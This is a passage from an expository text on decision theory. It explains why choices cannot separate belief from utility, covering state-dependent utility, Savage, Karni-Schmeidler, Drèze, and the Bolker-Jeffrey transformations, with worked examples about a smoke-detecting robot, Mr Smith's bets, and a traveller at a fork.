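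The third condition exists because two histories that look equivalent now might need different treatment later. *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* (2026) shows that any finite memory has to group histories in a way that meets this condition. Once an agent has stored two histories as the same memory, it can't tell them apart after the same further events.

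Haskell proves that, for problems with a fixed number of steps and preferences that satisfy certain axioms, grouping histories by these conditions gives the smallest memory that still lets the agent calculate values step by step. Any other memory that works must make at least the same distinctions. The smallest memory can still be large. If every detail of the past affects the agent's preferences, the agent has to remember every history separately.

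How much an agent needs to store also depends on whether it can choose what to keep. Suppose a sign at the start of a long corridor shows which way to turn at the end, 100 steps later. An agent that keeps only its most recent observations needs to store about 100 of them, while an agent that can choose might need only the sign and what it sees now. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) defines the smallest sufficient memory for an agent that can choose as the fewest stored observations that let it do as well as it could with the full history.

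An agent can also learn what to remember. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method for increasing total reward by jointly adjusting the agent's rules for updating its memory and for choosing actions. The designer doesn't have to know in advance which events matter, but the agent has to learn this from experience.

### Additive relative to what?

A Markov reward can represent the household's preferences about false alarms if the state includes how many there have been so far, but it can't represent the same preferences if the state includes only the smoke detector's current reading.

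The assumption that utility is a sum of Markov rewards restricts an agent's utility function only once we fix a description of the state. If we can add anything to the state, every utility function over finite histories satisfies the assumption, so the assumption implies nothing about what the agent wants. Redescribing outcomes to save the independence axiom raised a similar problem. But what we can add to the state is often limited in practice. A robot's state can include only what its sensors detect and its memory can hold, and there can be goals that no reward defined on that state can express.

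## When choices do not show which part is belief

One of the two robots that woke their households gave fire a probability of 2% with 900 units of utility at stake, and the other gave it 0.2% with 9,000 at stake. We can build many such pairs, whose members agree about every possible choice, by multiplying the probability of each state by any positive number and dividing every utility in that state by the same number. We then divide all the probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1 again.

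For example, we can multiply the 2% for fire by 49 and leave the 98% for no fire alone. Both numbers are now 0.98, so after we divide by their total of 1.96, each state has a probability of 50%. The utilities in the fire column shrink by a factor of 49:

| | Fire (50%) | No fire (50%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake the household | −2.04 | −5 | −3.52 |
| Stay silent | −20.41 | 0 | −10.20 |

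The new expected utilities are the original ones, −6.9 and −20, divided by 1.96. The trade would divide the expected utility of any other act by 1.96 too, so the order of the acts can't change. A robot that thinks fire is as likely as not, but minds it much less, will therefore always do what the first robot does.

In symbols, let k(s) be the number we choose for state s, and let K be the total of k(s) × P(s) over all the states. The new probabilities and utilities are

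Q(s) = k(s) × P(s) ÷ K and v(x, s) = u(x, s) ÷ k(s).

Here u(x, s) is the utility of outcome x in state s. When we multiply Q(s) by v(x, s), k(s) cancels and leaves the original product divided by K.

Choices can reveal the product of probability and utility for each state, but not the two factors separately. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, recommend writing the product as a single number. They point out that, with finitely many states, this gives the kind of sum Debreu studied, with states replacing the attributes of a flat and the sure-thing principle replacing strong separability. An agent can therefore be entitled to add across possible histories even if nobody can separate the likelihood in each term from the importance.

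An agent can even learn from evidence without separating likelihood from importance. When it finds out that some states are not actual, it can drop their terms from the sum and keep the rest. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, note that two agents related by the trade between likelihood and importance will have different probabilities after updating on the same evidence, but will still make the same choices.

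### A prize that is worth more in a fire

Savage's theorem derives exactly one probability function from an agent's choices by assuming that a prize has the same utility in every state. In the robot's table, no history appears under both fire and no fire, so we could rescale one column without giving any history two different utilities. But if the prize is money, which someone could win in either state, the same rescaling makes a dollar worth more in one state than in the other. Utility is *state-dependent* when the same prize has different utilities in different states.

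Real people's utilities are often like this. The robot's owner valued a bet on fire the same as a bet on drawing a red ball when two of the urn's hundred balls were red, which suggested a 2% probability of fire. But she may need money more after a fire, to pay for a hotel. If the prize is worth 2 to her in a fire and 1 otherwise, and her probability for fire is p, the bet on fire is worth 2p. The bet on the urn is worth 0.02 × (2p + 1 − p), because there might be a fire on the night she wins. The two bets are worth the same when p is just over 1%, about half the 2% her bets suggested.

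### Aumann's letter to Savage

The economist Robert Aumann made this objection in a private letter to Savage, published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. His example was a man whose wife faces a dangerous operation.

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works out four versions of the story. The operation will either cure Mrs Smith or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and she would like his expert opinion before she agrees to it. She asks a decision theorist to infer it from how he would bet sums of up to $100. In every version Mr Smith maximizes expected utility, and x dollars have a utility of x to him if she survives. The versions differ in what money would be worth to him if she died:

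| Husband | Utility of x dollars if she dies | His probability that she survives | Savage postulate he breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | Fourth |
| Ascetic | −x | 2/3 | Third |
| Devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 | None |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | None |

The cautious husband would take fewer risks without his wife's support. Savage's fourth postulate requires that if you prefer betting on one event to betting on another, you still prefer it when the prize changes. Suppose one bet pays if she dies, and another pays if she survives and a red ball is drawn from an urn in which one ball in five is red. The second event has a probability of 1/10. With a prize of $100, the first bet is worth ½ × √100 = 5 and the second is worth 1/10 × 100 = 10. With a prize of $9, they are worth 1.5 and 0.9. He therefore prefers the second bet at $100 and the first at $9, which violates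 the postulate. Anyone who inferred from his bets which event he thinks is more likely would get a different answer for each prize, although his beliefs stay the same.

If his wife died, the ascetic husband would give up worldly things and prefer to have less money. This breaks the third postulate, which requires him to rank prizes in the same order in every state that matters to him. Before the operation he still prefers a sure dollar to nothing, because ⅔ − ⅓ is positive. But a one-dollar bet on her death is worth −⅓ to him, while a bet on something impossible is worth 0. If we inferred his beliefs from his bets, we would conclude that he thinks her death is less likely than something impossible. A decision theorist who sees either postulate broken can at least tell that something is wrong.

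There is no such warning in the other two cases. Nothing would matter to the devastated husband if his wife died, so he would never give up a cent for a bet that pays only if she dies. His choices satisfy all of Savage's postulates, but Savage's method gives her death a probability of zero. Similarly, a political expert who would regard a candidate's victory as a catastrophe might refuse to bet on him at any odds, even if she were sure he would win.

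If his wife died, the downhearted husband would carry on but enjoy everything half as much. He gives her a ½ chance of surviving, so a bet that pays x dollars if she survives is worth ½ × x to him, and one that pays x dollars if she dies is worth ½ × ½x. He therefore bets exactly like someone who values money equally in both cases and thinks she has a 2/3 chance of surviving. If Mrs Smith inferred his beliefs from his bets, she would think he was more confident of her survival than he is.

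Savage's uniqueness result holds if we assume that utility does not depend on the state. The postulates guarantee that some probability and state-independent utility will fit the agent's choices, but not that these are the agent's actual probability and utility. According to Baccelli, even choices that satisfy every postulate support only one firm conclusion about belief, which is that an agent who cares what he gets when an event happens must give that event a probability above zero.

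Bets can reveal more if we assume that utility stays the same across some of the possibilities. Karni and Schmeidler weaken Savage's fourth postulate in this way. They divide the states into groups and require consistent betting only on events within one group. If money has the same utility to Mr Smith whether his wife recovers quickly or slowly, his bets show how likely he thinks a quick recovery is, given that she survives, but not how likely he thinks she is to survive.

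### Dollars and yen

We can't solve this problem by picking a prize whose value doesn't change, because we can't identify that prize from choices. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane published an example in 1990 that shows why.

Suppose a dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen tomorrow, and an investor's utility is proportional to the number of dollars she receives. She is indifferent between three tickets, each of which pays a dollar if a different one of these rates occurs. Savage's method therefore gives each rate a probability of 1/3.

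If the tickets pay 3,000 yen instead, she is no longer indifferent between them:

| Exchange rate | Value of 3,000 yen | Probability from dollar bets | Probability from yen bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 yen | $30 | 0.3333 | 0.4054 |
| 125 yen | $24 | 0.3333 | 0.3243 |
| 150 yen | $20 | 0.3333 | 0.2703 |

She now likes the first ticket best and the third least. Someone who assumed that a yen always has the same utility would set the probabilities in proportion to 30, 24 and 20. These numbers add up to 74, so the first probability is 30/74, or 0.4054.

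Both descriptions predict every choice the investor will make. Under the first description, the first yen ticket is worth 1/3 × 30 = 10 and the second ticket 1/3 × 24 = 8. Under the second description, they are worth 0.4054 × 3,000 = 1,216 and 0.3243 × 3,000 = 973. The first ticket is worth 1.25 times as much as the second either way. In the first description, the dollar has constant utility and the yen's utility depends on the state. In the second, the reverse is true. Both satisfy all of Savage's postulates.

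Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, uses a version of this example with two exchange rates and observes that the probabilities depend on the choice of currency, which is a matter of convention. We know that 1/3 is the investor's real probability because we said her utility was proportional to dollars. A bookmaker in Tokyo who saw only her bets would not know this. He could ask which currency keeps its purchasing power, but then he would have to assume that the same basket of goods is equally useful to her at every exchange rate.

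The same example also shows that we can't tell from an agent's bets alone whether she cares about an event in itself. This matters because the philosopher Frank Ramsey wanted to measure belief by starting from an event that the agent doesn't care about in itself and thinks is as likely as not. Some of his followers look for such an event in the agent's choices. They offer one prize if the event happens and another if it doesn't, and check that she never minds swapping the two. But Baccelli shows that she would also never mind if the event had a probability of 1/3 and every prize were worth twice as much to her when it happened.

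### Risk-neutral probabilities

Prices in financial markets routinely reflect both how likely an outcome is and how much an extra dollar matters in it. Suppose a slump and a boom are equally likely, and an extra dollar is worth twice as much to investors in a slump. One contract pays a dollar in a slump and another pays a dollar in a boom. Together they guarantee a dollar, so if we ignore interest, their prices add up to a dollar. The first contract is worth ½ × 2 = 1 unit of utility and the second ½ × 1 = ½, so the first costs twice as much, about 67 cents compared with 33 cents.

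Someone who read these prices as probabilities would conclude that the chance of a slump was 2/3. Economists call 2/3 and 1/3 *risk-neutral probabilities*. Investors who cared only about the expected amount of money would have to believe these probabilities for the prices to be the same.

For pricing, these numbers are more useful than real beliefs. A share that will be worth $90 in a slump and $120 in a boom should cost ⅔ × 90 + ⅓ × 120 = $100. Its expected value by the investors' own beliefs is $105, but they pay $5 less because the share is worth least when they need money most. A trader can find the price without knowing what anybody believes, but an official can't tell from the prices how likely investors think a slump is.

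A dollar may be worth more to investors in a slump for two reasons. They might have the same utility function as at other times but be poorer, so an extra dollar matters more. Or they might value an extra dollar more in a slump even at the same level of wealth, which is state-dependent utility in the strict sense. Small trades look the same in either case.

Karni and Schmeidler's definition of subjective probability works similarly. They start from Kenneth Arrow's result that, if a safe asset earns nothing, a risk-averse investor will put some money into a risky asset exactly when its expected gain is positive. When utility is state-dependent, choices don't determine a unique probability, so they don't determine whether the expected gain is positive. Karni and Schmeidler restore the result by rescaling utility so that the first extra dollar is worth 1 in every state, and adjusting the probabilities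 to compensate.

Suppose an asset gains $3 in a boom and loses $2 in a slump. If each has a probability of one half, the asset has an expected gain of 50 cents, so an investor following Arrow's rule would buy some. But a dollar lost in the slump lowers her utility by twice as much as a dollar gained in the boom raises it, so even a small investment lowers her expected utility. With Karni and Schmeidler's probabilities of 1/3 for the boom and 2/3 for the slump, the asset has an expected loss of 33 cents, and an investor following the rule would correctly not buy. Karni and Schmeidler acknowledge that these probabilities need not represent what she believes. The probabilities can also change when she becomes richer, even if she has learned nothing about the economy.

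Another way to fix the scale is to set the worst outcome in each state to 0 and the best to 1. For the downhearted husband, this again gives a probability of 2/3 that his wife survives, because it treats $100 as equally valuable whether she lives or dies. Any such rule picks out one probability function, but his bets don't determine which rule to use.

### Putting the state into the prize

According to Baccelli, Savage answered Aumann by redescribing the prizes. Mr Smith would win either "$50 and my wife has survived" or "$50 and my wife has died". These are different prizes, so their utilities can differ, and the violations of the third and fourth postulates disappear.

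But, as in the Allais case, Savage's theorem would then require Mr Smith to rank an act that leads to "$50 and my wife has survived" even if the operation kills her. If he could rank such acts, we could hold the prizes fixed and vary only the event he was betting on, because each prize would include a living wife whichever way the operation went. Nobody could offer him such a bet, so the redescription adds preferences about impossible acts to his actual choices.

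Baccelli also objects that redescription rules out state-dependent utility. Insurance economists regularly assume that the utility of money depends on whether a person is ill or well. A solution should let us say this when it is true and still find out what people believe.

A less drastic approach is to look for a prize that the agent values equally in every state. If Mr Smith cared just as much about a gift to a distant charity whether or not his wife survived, his bets with such gifts as prizes would reveal how probable he thinks her survival is. Wakker and Zank list assuming that such prizes exist as one of the ways researchers have tried to identify probability. The assumption is often sensible for a particular person, but as the yen and dollar example shows, we can't infer it from the choices themselves.

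### Lotteries over prizes and states

*An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) supplements the agent's ordinary choices with answers to questions about lotteries. Each outcome of a lottery combines a prize with a state and has a stated probability. For example, one lottery might give a 30% chance of "my wife survives and I win $100" and a 70% chance of "my wife dies and I win nothing". Mr Smith is to imagine that these probabilities are correct, so his answers depend only on his utilities and not on his own opinion about the operation.

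The method has three steps, which we can follow with the downhearted husband:

1. We use lotteries with stated probabilities to measure his utilities. We assign 0 to "she dies and I win nothing" and 1 to "she survives and I win $100". Suppose he finds "she dies and I win $100" exactly as good as a 0.05% chance of the best outcome and a 99.95% chance of the worst, and "she survives and I win nothing" as good as a 99.9% chance of the best. Then winning $100 adds 0.0005 if she dies and 0.001 if she survives, which is twice as much.
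2. We look at his real bets. He is indifferent between winning $50 if she survives and $100 if she dies, so a dollar counts twice as much in his bets if it depends on her survival.
3. We divide the second ratio by the first. A dollar's weight in his bets is its utility multiplied by his probability. Both ratios are two to one, so his probabilities for the two states must be equal.

Karni and Schmeidler need an axiom to connect a man's preferences over bets, where he uses his own probabilities, with his preferences over imaginary lotteries, where the probabilities are stated. Roughly, if two options differ only in what happens in one state, he must rank them the same way in both cases. For example, if he prefers more money in the event of his wife's death when he bets, he must also prefer it when he considers the imaginary lotteries.

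The method reveals the beliefs of the cautious, ascetic and downhearted husbands. It also shows that the devastated husband ignores bets on his wife's death because money would then mean nothing to him, not because he thinks she can't die. But we still can't learn what probability he gives to her death, because his answers and bets would be the same for any probability above zero.

It is hard to say what these extra preferences are about. Some correspond to choices that people could make. In one of Karni and Schmeidler's examples, a football fan can go to the stadium or watch the game on television. Before hearing the weather forecast, he can say that he will stay at home unless the chance of rain is below 10%. He is comparing two options under the same stated probability, and we could wait for the forecast to see what he does.

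But the method also asks him to compare being in the stadium in the rain with being at home in the sunshine. The weather differs between these options, and he can't choose it. Mr Smith likewise has to compare outcomes in which his wife has certainly died with outcomes in which she has certainly survived. Baccelli calls these impossible choices, since nobody can act on two conflicting beliefs at once. Unlike Savage's redescribed acts, each outcome is possible in itself.

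Karni and Schmeidler reply that people do sometimes reveal preferences of this kind. A traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land changes her probabilities of living to different ages, which shows that she prefers the new probabilities to the old ones. This is a fair point about the traveller, but it doesn't apply to someone who can't influence the event.

A 1983 version by Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind avoids the impossible comparisons by using only options with the same stated probabilities. Baccelli reports that this isn't enough to identify an agent's beliefs uniquely.

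### Choices that influence the state

The economist Jacques Drèze started from cases like the traveller's. In his example, we want to know how likely an archer thinks he is to hit a target. If we offer him $100 for missing, he can miss on purpose. Economists call this *moral hazard*, and it normally makes beliefs harder to infer from bets. Drèze saw in 1961 that it can also help, because the agent's influence limits which trades between probability and utility are possible.

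Suppose the archer has an 80% chance of hitting the target when a bet rewards a hit, and a 10% chance when a bet rewards a miss. We can try to multiply the probability of a hit by a and the probability of a miss by b, and divide the utilities to match. The probabilities for the first bet now add up to 0.8a + 0.2b, and those for the second to 0.1a + 0.9b. To turn them back into probabilities, we have to divide by these totals. If the totals differ, we divide the values of the two bets by different numbers, which could change their order. So we need

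0.8a + 0.2b = 0.1a + 0.9b,

which holds only if a = b. In that case, dividing by the total undoes the multiplication, and the archer's probabilities are the same as before. If he always had an 80% chance of hitting, only the first total would matter and any positive a and b would work.

Baccelli's later paper proves more generally that the trade is impossible if the agent's acts produce at least as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states. The sets are independent if we can't get any of them by adding and subtracting multiples of the others. Baccelli assumes that influencing the state doesn't itself lower the agent's utility, and that the utility of a prize can depend on the state but not on the act that led to it. The second assumption might not hold for an archer who would be ashamed of missing deliberately.

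This remedy uses only real choices, but it requires that the agent be able to influence the event in question. Mr Smith can't affect the operation if another surgeon performs it, and an economic forecaster can't bring about a recession. Several decision theorists had concluded that, without such influence, choices can never fully reveal belief.

Baccelli disagrees, because the algebra requires only that the weights on the states vary between acts. They vary even for some agents who have no influence, such as Rhoda, who follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p². When she bets on a fair coin, the side on which she does better gets a weight of 1/4 and the other side gets 3/4. The totals for a bet on heads and a bet on tails are ¼a + ¾b and ¾a + ¼b, so again a must equal b.

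Rhoda's weights of 1/4 and 3/4 aren't her probabilities, because they also reflect how much more she cares about the worse outcome. Baccelli concedes that weights of this kind combine belief with other attitudes. For an agent who maximizes expected utility and can't influence the state, his result doesn't let us separate belief from those attitudes.

### Asking for beliefs directly

Mrs Smith could also ask her husband what he thinks her chances are. Economists have been reluctant to rely on such answers because people risk nothing by giving them. Mr Smith might want to reassure her, or might never have put a number on her chances. A bet, by contrast, shows what he is prepared to act on. But Baccelli quotes the decision theorist Robert Nau as holding that true probabilities make sense only if we take them as basic and learn about them from what people say.

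We can separate his beliefs from his utilities by asking him how likely she is to survive, provided he answers honestly. If he says that she has an even chance, his two-to-one bets imply that a dollar would be worth half as much to him if she died. Here we infer his utilities from his beliefs, whereas Karni and Schmeidler's method infers beliefs from utilities.

But we can't tell from his bets whether he is honest. Suppose he says that she has a 90% chance of surviving. His bets still fit this if a dollar would be worth 4.5 times as much to him if she died, because 0.9 × 1 is twice 0.1 × 4.5. By changing how much more or less a dollar would be worth to him if she died, we can fit the same bets to any answer other than 0% or 100%. Researchers who ask language models for probabilities face the same difficulty. To doubt his answer, Mrs Smith has to rely on something else she knows, such as how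 he has talked about similar patients, or how likely he is to want money more without her.

For many purposes we don't need to separate probability from utility. An insurer that wants to know which policies Mr Smith will buy needs only the products of the two, which his choices can reveal. But an insurer covering a rare disaster may have few records and may have to ask an expert how likely the disaster is. Like Mrs Smith, that insurer wants to use someone else's belief in its own decision, and doesn't need the expert's feelings about the disaster.

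## Jeffrey's theory: trading probability against utility

Savage's theory requires Mr Smith to rank an act that would lead to "$50 and my wife has survived" even if the operation killed her. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided this in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), where agents rank only events they think could happen. An agent prefers one event to another if it would rather learn that the first has happened.

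*Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (Samet and Schmeidler, 2019) gives the example of Eve, who has sent a paper to a journal. The journal will accept it, reject it or ask for revisions, and the editor will be either Alice or Bob. Eve doesn't care who edits her paper, but she will be happier to learn that Alice has it if Alice is more likely than Bob to accept it.

The *desirability* of an event, V, is the agent's expected utility given that the event happens. If A and B are exclusive, which means that they can't both happen, then

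V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] ÷ [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose Eve thinks acceptance, revision and rejection are equally likely, and their desirabilities are 1, 0.5 and 0. Then "accepted or sent back for revision" has a desirability of 0.75.

### The agent's own acts

Savage's agent assigns no probabilities to its own acts, but in Jeffrey's theory an act such as "I wake the household" is an event like any other, with both a probability and a desirability. Suppose the home robot thinks it is as likely to wake the household as to stay silent, whether or not there is a fire. Waking them still has a desirability of −6.9, but the fire now has one too. It is −550, the average of −100 for an announced fire and −1000 for an unannounced one. If the robot were 99% sure that it would wake everyone, the fire's desirability would rise to −109.

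So desirability depends on what the agent believes as well as what it wants. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) presents an argument that this is true of everything we value. One of Savage's examples of an outcome was a refreshing swim with friends. But you might get cramp while swimming, and even drown, so how good the swim is depends on how likely you think these are.

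*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025) recommends Jeffrey's theory for agents that are part of the world they reason about, because these agents can have beliefs about what they will do.

However, choosing the act with the highest desirability has a well-known problem. Broome describes a prisoner's dilemma between you and a twin who thinks very much as you do. If you both act nice, you each get 5, and if you both act nasty, you each get 1. If only one of you acts nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose there is a 90% chance that your twin will do whatever you do. Then the desirability of acting nice is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and the desirability of acting nasty is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But your choice doesn't affect hers, and whatever she does, you get more by acting nasty. *Causal decision theorists* conclude that you should judge acts by what they are likely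 to cause, not by what they are evidence for.

Broome accepts that this objection may work against Jeffrey's theory as a theory of decision, but not as a theory of value. Learning that you were going to act nice would be good news, even if acting nasty is the right choice. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* similarly separates Jeffrey's way of describing beliefs and desires from the rule for choosing acts. A causal decision theorist can accept the description but reject the rule.

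### Preference as a ratio of two measures

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory in the 1960s. The agent's preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous in a certain sense, and must meet two further conditions:

- *Averaging*: if A and B are exclusive and the agent prefers A to B, it ranks "A or B" between them. If it is indifferent between A and B, it finds "A or B" equally good.
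- *Impartiality*: suppose A and B are exclusive and equally desirable. If adding some third event C to each of them leaves the agent indifferent, where C is exclusive of both and better or worse than they are, then adding any other event that is exclusive of both must leave it indifferent too.

The second condition is about probability. Suppose A and B both have a desirability of 0, and C has a desirability of 10 and a probability of 10%. If A also has a probability of 10%, "A or C" has a desirability of 5. If B has a probability of 30%, "B or C" has a desirability of only 2.5, because B's higher probability gives C less weight in the average. The agent is indifferent between the two combinations only if A and B are equally likely, so whether the agent is indifferent shouldn't depend on which C we choose.

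Averaging is much weaker than the independence axiom. Independence lets us mix two prospects in any proportions, while events in Jeffrey's theory keep their own probabilities when we combine them. The theorem also assumes that we can always divide an event into smaller ones, as we divided the swim into one with cramp and one without.

To state Bolker's result, let Q(A) = P(A) × V(A). If we multiply both sides of the formula for V(A or B) by P(A or B), we get

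Q(A or B) = P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B) = Q(A) + Q(B).

So Q adds over exclusive events, as probability does, although it can be negative. Bolker proved that if preferences meet his conditions, there are measures P and Q such that the agent prefers A to B exactly when Q(A)/P(A) is greater than Q(B)/P(B). We can therefore still add across possible histories, but we add products of likelihood and utility.

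In 2009 Vladimir Nesov, who writes about decision theory online, suggested treating P and Q as equals. If there are finitely many histories, we can choose the zero and unit of utility so that every utility is positive and Q adds up to 1. Q then obeys all the rules of probability. If we add 0.5 to each of Eve's utilities, her two measures are:

| | P | Q | Q ÷ P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.5 |
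| Revision | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Accepted | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.5 |

Eve can even update both measures the same way. If she learns that the journal hasn't rejected her paper, she removes the first row and rescales each column to add up to 1. P becomes 1/2 for each remaining result, and Q becomes 0.4 for revision and 0.6 for acceptance. The ratios are now 0.8 and 1.2, so the order stays the same. Nesov concluded that we can't tell from the preferences alone that P is the measure of belief.

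### The Bolker-Jeffrey transformations

We can mix the two measures without changing any preference. Let

P′ = dP + cQ and Q′ = bP + aQ.

The new desirability is Q′/P′, so

V′ = (aV + b) ÷ (cV + d).

The new measures represent the same preferences if ad − bc is positive, P′ is positive for every event the agent ranks, and P′ adds up to 1. Bolker showed that no other pairs of measures represent those preferences. If c = 0, only the zero and unit of utility change. Otherwise the probabilities change too.

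The AI researcher Abram Demski explains this with a picture he credits to Scott Garrabrant. We draw each event as an arrow that goes P units to the right and Q units up. The arrow's slope is the event's desirability, and placing the arrows for A and B end to end gives the arrow for "A or B". If we stretch, slant or rotate the whole picture, the steeper of two arrows stays steeper, as long as we don't flip the picture over and every arrow still points to the right.

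If we set the average utility over all histories to 0 and keep Q fixed, the transformation is simply

P′ = P × (1 + cV) and V′ = V ÷ (1 + cV).

In Jeffrey's theory we can again trade likelihood against importance, but the multiplier has to be 1 + cV, which depends on how good an event is. In Savage's theory, where this kind of trade made state-dependent utility a problem, we could choose a separate multiplier for each state. When we raised the robot's probability of fire from 2% to 50%, the utility of an announced fire rose to −2.04, above the −5 for a false alarm. That didn't matter there, because a robot that chooses only between waking people and staying silent never has to compare those two histories. In Jeffrey's theory it does have to compare them, and it would much rather learn that there was a false alarm than a fire, so we can't make a trade that reverses this preference.

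If c is positive, good events become more likely and bad ones less likely. Samet and Schmeidler call the new probabilities more optimistic. They call the new utilities more content, because each further improvement adds relatively less. In their numerical example, applied here to Eve, the probabilities of rejection, revision and acceptance change from 1/3 each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the utility of revision rises from 0.5 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. With either the old or the new probabilities and utilities, Eve is indifferent between "revision" and "either accepted or rejected".

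By varying c, we can give acceptance any probability between 0 and 2/3, while revision stays at 1/3. But Eve's preferences do determine how likely Alice is to be the editor, given that the journal accepts the paper, because all the ways of being accepted are equally desirable and so have the same multiplier.

The possible values of c depend on how good and how bad events can be, because 1 + cV must be positive for every event. If events can be arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, any positive c fails for some very bad event and any negative c fails for some very good one, so c must be 0 and the probabilities are unique. If desirability has a lower limit but no upper limit, we can still use a positive c, and the new desirabilities never reach 1/c. Broome notes that an endless series of ever better events therefore needn't contain anything extremely desirable.

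Other decision theories exclude unlimited utilities because of the St. Petersburg game, which offers a 1/2 chance of a prize worth 2, a 1/4 chance of one worth 4, a 1/8 chance of one worth 8, and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Broome replies that Jeffrey's agent doesn't have to rank this game, because nobody can attach prizes to whatever probabilities they like. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, still considers the game a compelling reason not to have preferences with unlimited utilities. If he is right, a rational agent's preferences over events are never enough to determine its probabilities.

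### Two paths and two worlds

Demski illustrates the transformation with a traveller at a fork in the road. She may be in Left World, where the left path leads to a rich and generous city and the right path to badlands full of bandits. Or she may be in Right World, where the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. She thinks the two worlds are equally likely and hasn't decided which way to go, so each combination of path and world has a probability of 1/4. We now replace P with P + 0.5Q:

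| | P | V | Q | New P | New V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.667 |
| Right path, Left World | 0.25 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Left path, Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.125 | 0.1875 | −0.667 |
| Right path, Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |

Originally, going left has a desirability of 0.25 and going right has a desirability of −0.25. With the new numbers, going left has a probability of 0.375 + 0.1875 = 0.5625 and a Q of 0.125, so its desirability is 0.125 ÷ 0.5625 = 0.222. The desirability of going right is −0.125 ÷ 0.4375 = −0.286, so the traveller still goes left.

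But the path is now evidence about the world. The probability of Left World is 0.375 ÷ 0.5625, or 2/3, if she goes left, and only 2/7 if she goes right. The traveller now expects to be lucky, and puts her chance of ending up somewhere good at 69% instead of 50%. If we subtract 0.5Q instead of adding it, she expects to be unlucky. Going left then lowers the probability of Left World to 2/7, but she still prefers to go left.

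### Are the new probabilities beliefs?

The obvious objection is that the traveller thought her choice had nothing to do with which world she was in. In the twin's case, the correlation existed because you and your twin think alike, but here we introduced one by algebra.

Demski agrees that this is strange, but argues that it follows from Jeffrey's theory. The traveller's preferences rank every combination of path and world, and every union of these combinations, but don't include the judgment that path and world are independent. An observer who knows only her preferences can't tell whether the traveller considers path and world independent or expects to be lucky, and the traveller will make the same choice in either case.

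This last point depends on her ranking acts by desirability. Suppose she can also camp where she is, which is worth 0.2 in both worlds, and all six combinations are equally likely. With the original numbers, going left is worth 0.25, more than camping. After the same transformation, the desirabilities of going left and camping are 0.222 and 0.182 (up to a common factor), so going left is still better. But a causal decision theorist would give Left World a probability of 1/2 whichever path she took, because her choice can't affect it. With the new utilities, she would value going left at 0.5 × 0.667 − 0.5 × 0.667 = 0 and prefer to camp. She could avoid this by transforming her probabilities separately on the supposition of each act, but the new probabilities would then imply that choosing a path changes which world she is in.

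Joyce argues that we shouldn't expect preferences to determine beliefs. He gives the agent a second ranking, which orders events by how confident the agent is in them. If this ranking obeys certain axioms of its own and fits the preferences, exactly one probability function both represents the ranking and combines with a desirability function to represent the preferences.

In the traveller's case, a single comparison of likelihood is enough to fix the probabilities. Suppose she considers "left path, Left World" and "right path, Left World" equally likely. Under a transformation with constant c, their probabilities are 0.25 × (1 + c) and 0.25 × (1 − c). These are equal only if c = 0, which leaves the original probabilities unchanged.

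Joyce also explains why it would be odd for preferences to determine everything an agent believes. Bounded preferences often leave open which of a very good event and a very bad event is more likely. If agents could believe only what their preferences determined, an agent with such preferences couldn't form an opinion about this, but one that "felt things more strongly" could. How strongly an agent wants things shouldn't limit what it can believe. A Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think that some events are unlikely. Joyce concludes that the laws of probability are a separate requirement on belief, since an agent could violate them without violating any requirement on its preferences.

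The physicist Edwin Jaynes also gave probability a basis of its own. American Scientist's *Honesty in Inference* explains that he saw the rules for adding and multiplying probabilities as basic requirements of plausible reasoning. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), Jaynes pointed out that once we know how bad each error would be, what data we have and how likely each hypothesis made those data, the remaining choice between reasonable decisions depends on our prior probabilities. He therefore wanted a principled way to assign them. His principle of maximum entropy, a step towards this, is to spread probability as evenly as our information allows. If the traveller knows only that there are four combinations, she should give each of them 1/4 rather than the uneven probabilities in the transformed table.

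Nesov took the opposite view, that choosing a prior is part of specifying what an agent prefers. Some people go further and treat probability as a measure of how much an agent cares about a possible world. The transformations are compatible with that view but don't establish it. They show that preferences over events leave some freedom in how we divide Q into probability and utility, whereas Joyce and Jaynes appeal to something besides preferences. If the traveller has a separate opinion about how likely the worlds are, we have no reason to ignore it just because we can't infer it from what she wants.

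We could also try to determine the probabilities by using more preferences. Samet and Schmeidler consider an agent that has a separate desirability ranking for each act. If these rankings agree in certain ways, including about which events are more likely, a single pair of probability and utility functions represents them all. For the traveller, requiring Left World to have the same probability on both paths again forces c to be 0. But their theorem needs a ranking for every act that makes each consequence possible, however the act assigns consequences to states. That brings back acts nobody could perform, which Jeffrey wanted to avoid.

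### Expectations without utilities for complete histories

We usually calculate an event's expected utility from the utilities of the complete histories in which it happens. Bolker's version of Jeffrey's theory doesn't require complete histories, because we can always describe an event in more detail. The agent has a desirability for each event, which we don't have to calculate from anything more basic. If we split an event into parts, its desirability must equal the probability-weighted average of the parts' desirabilities.

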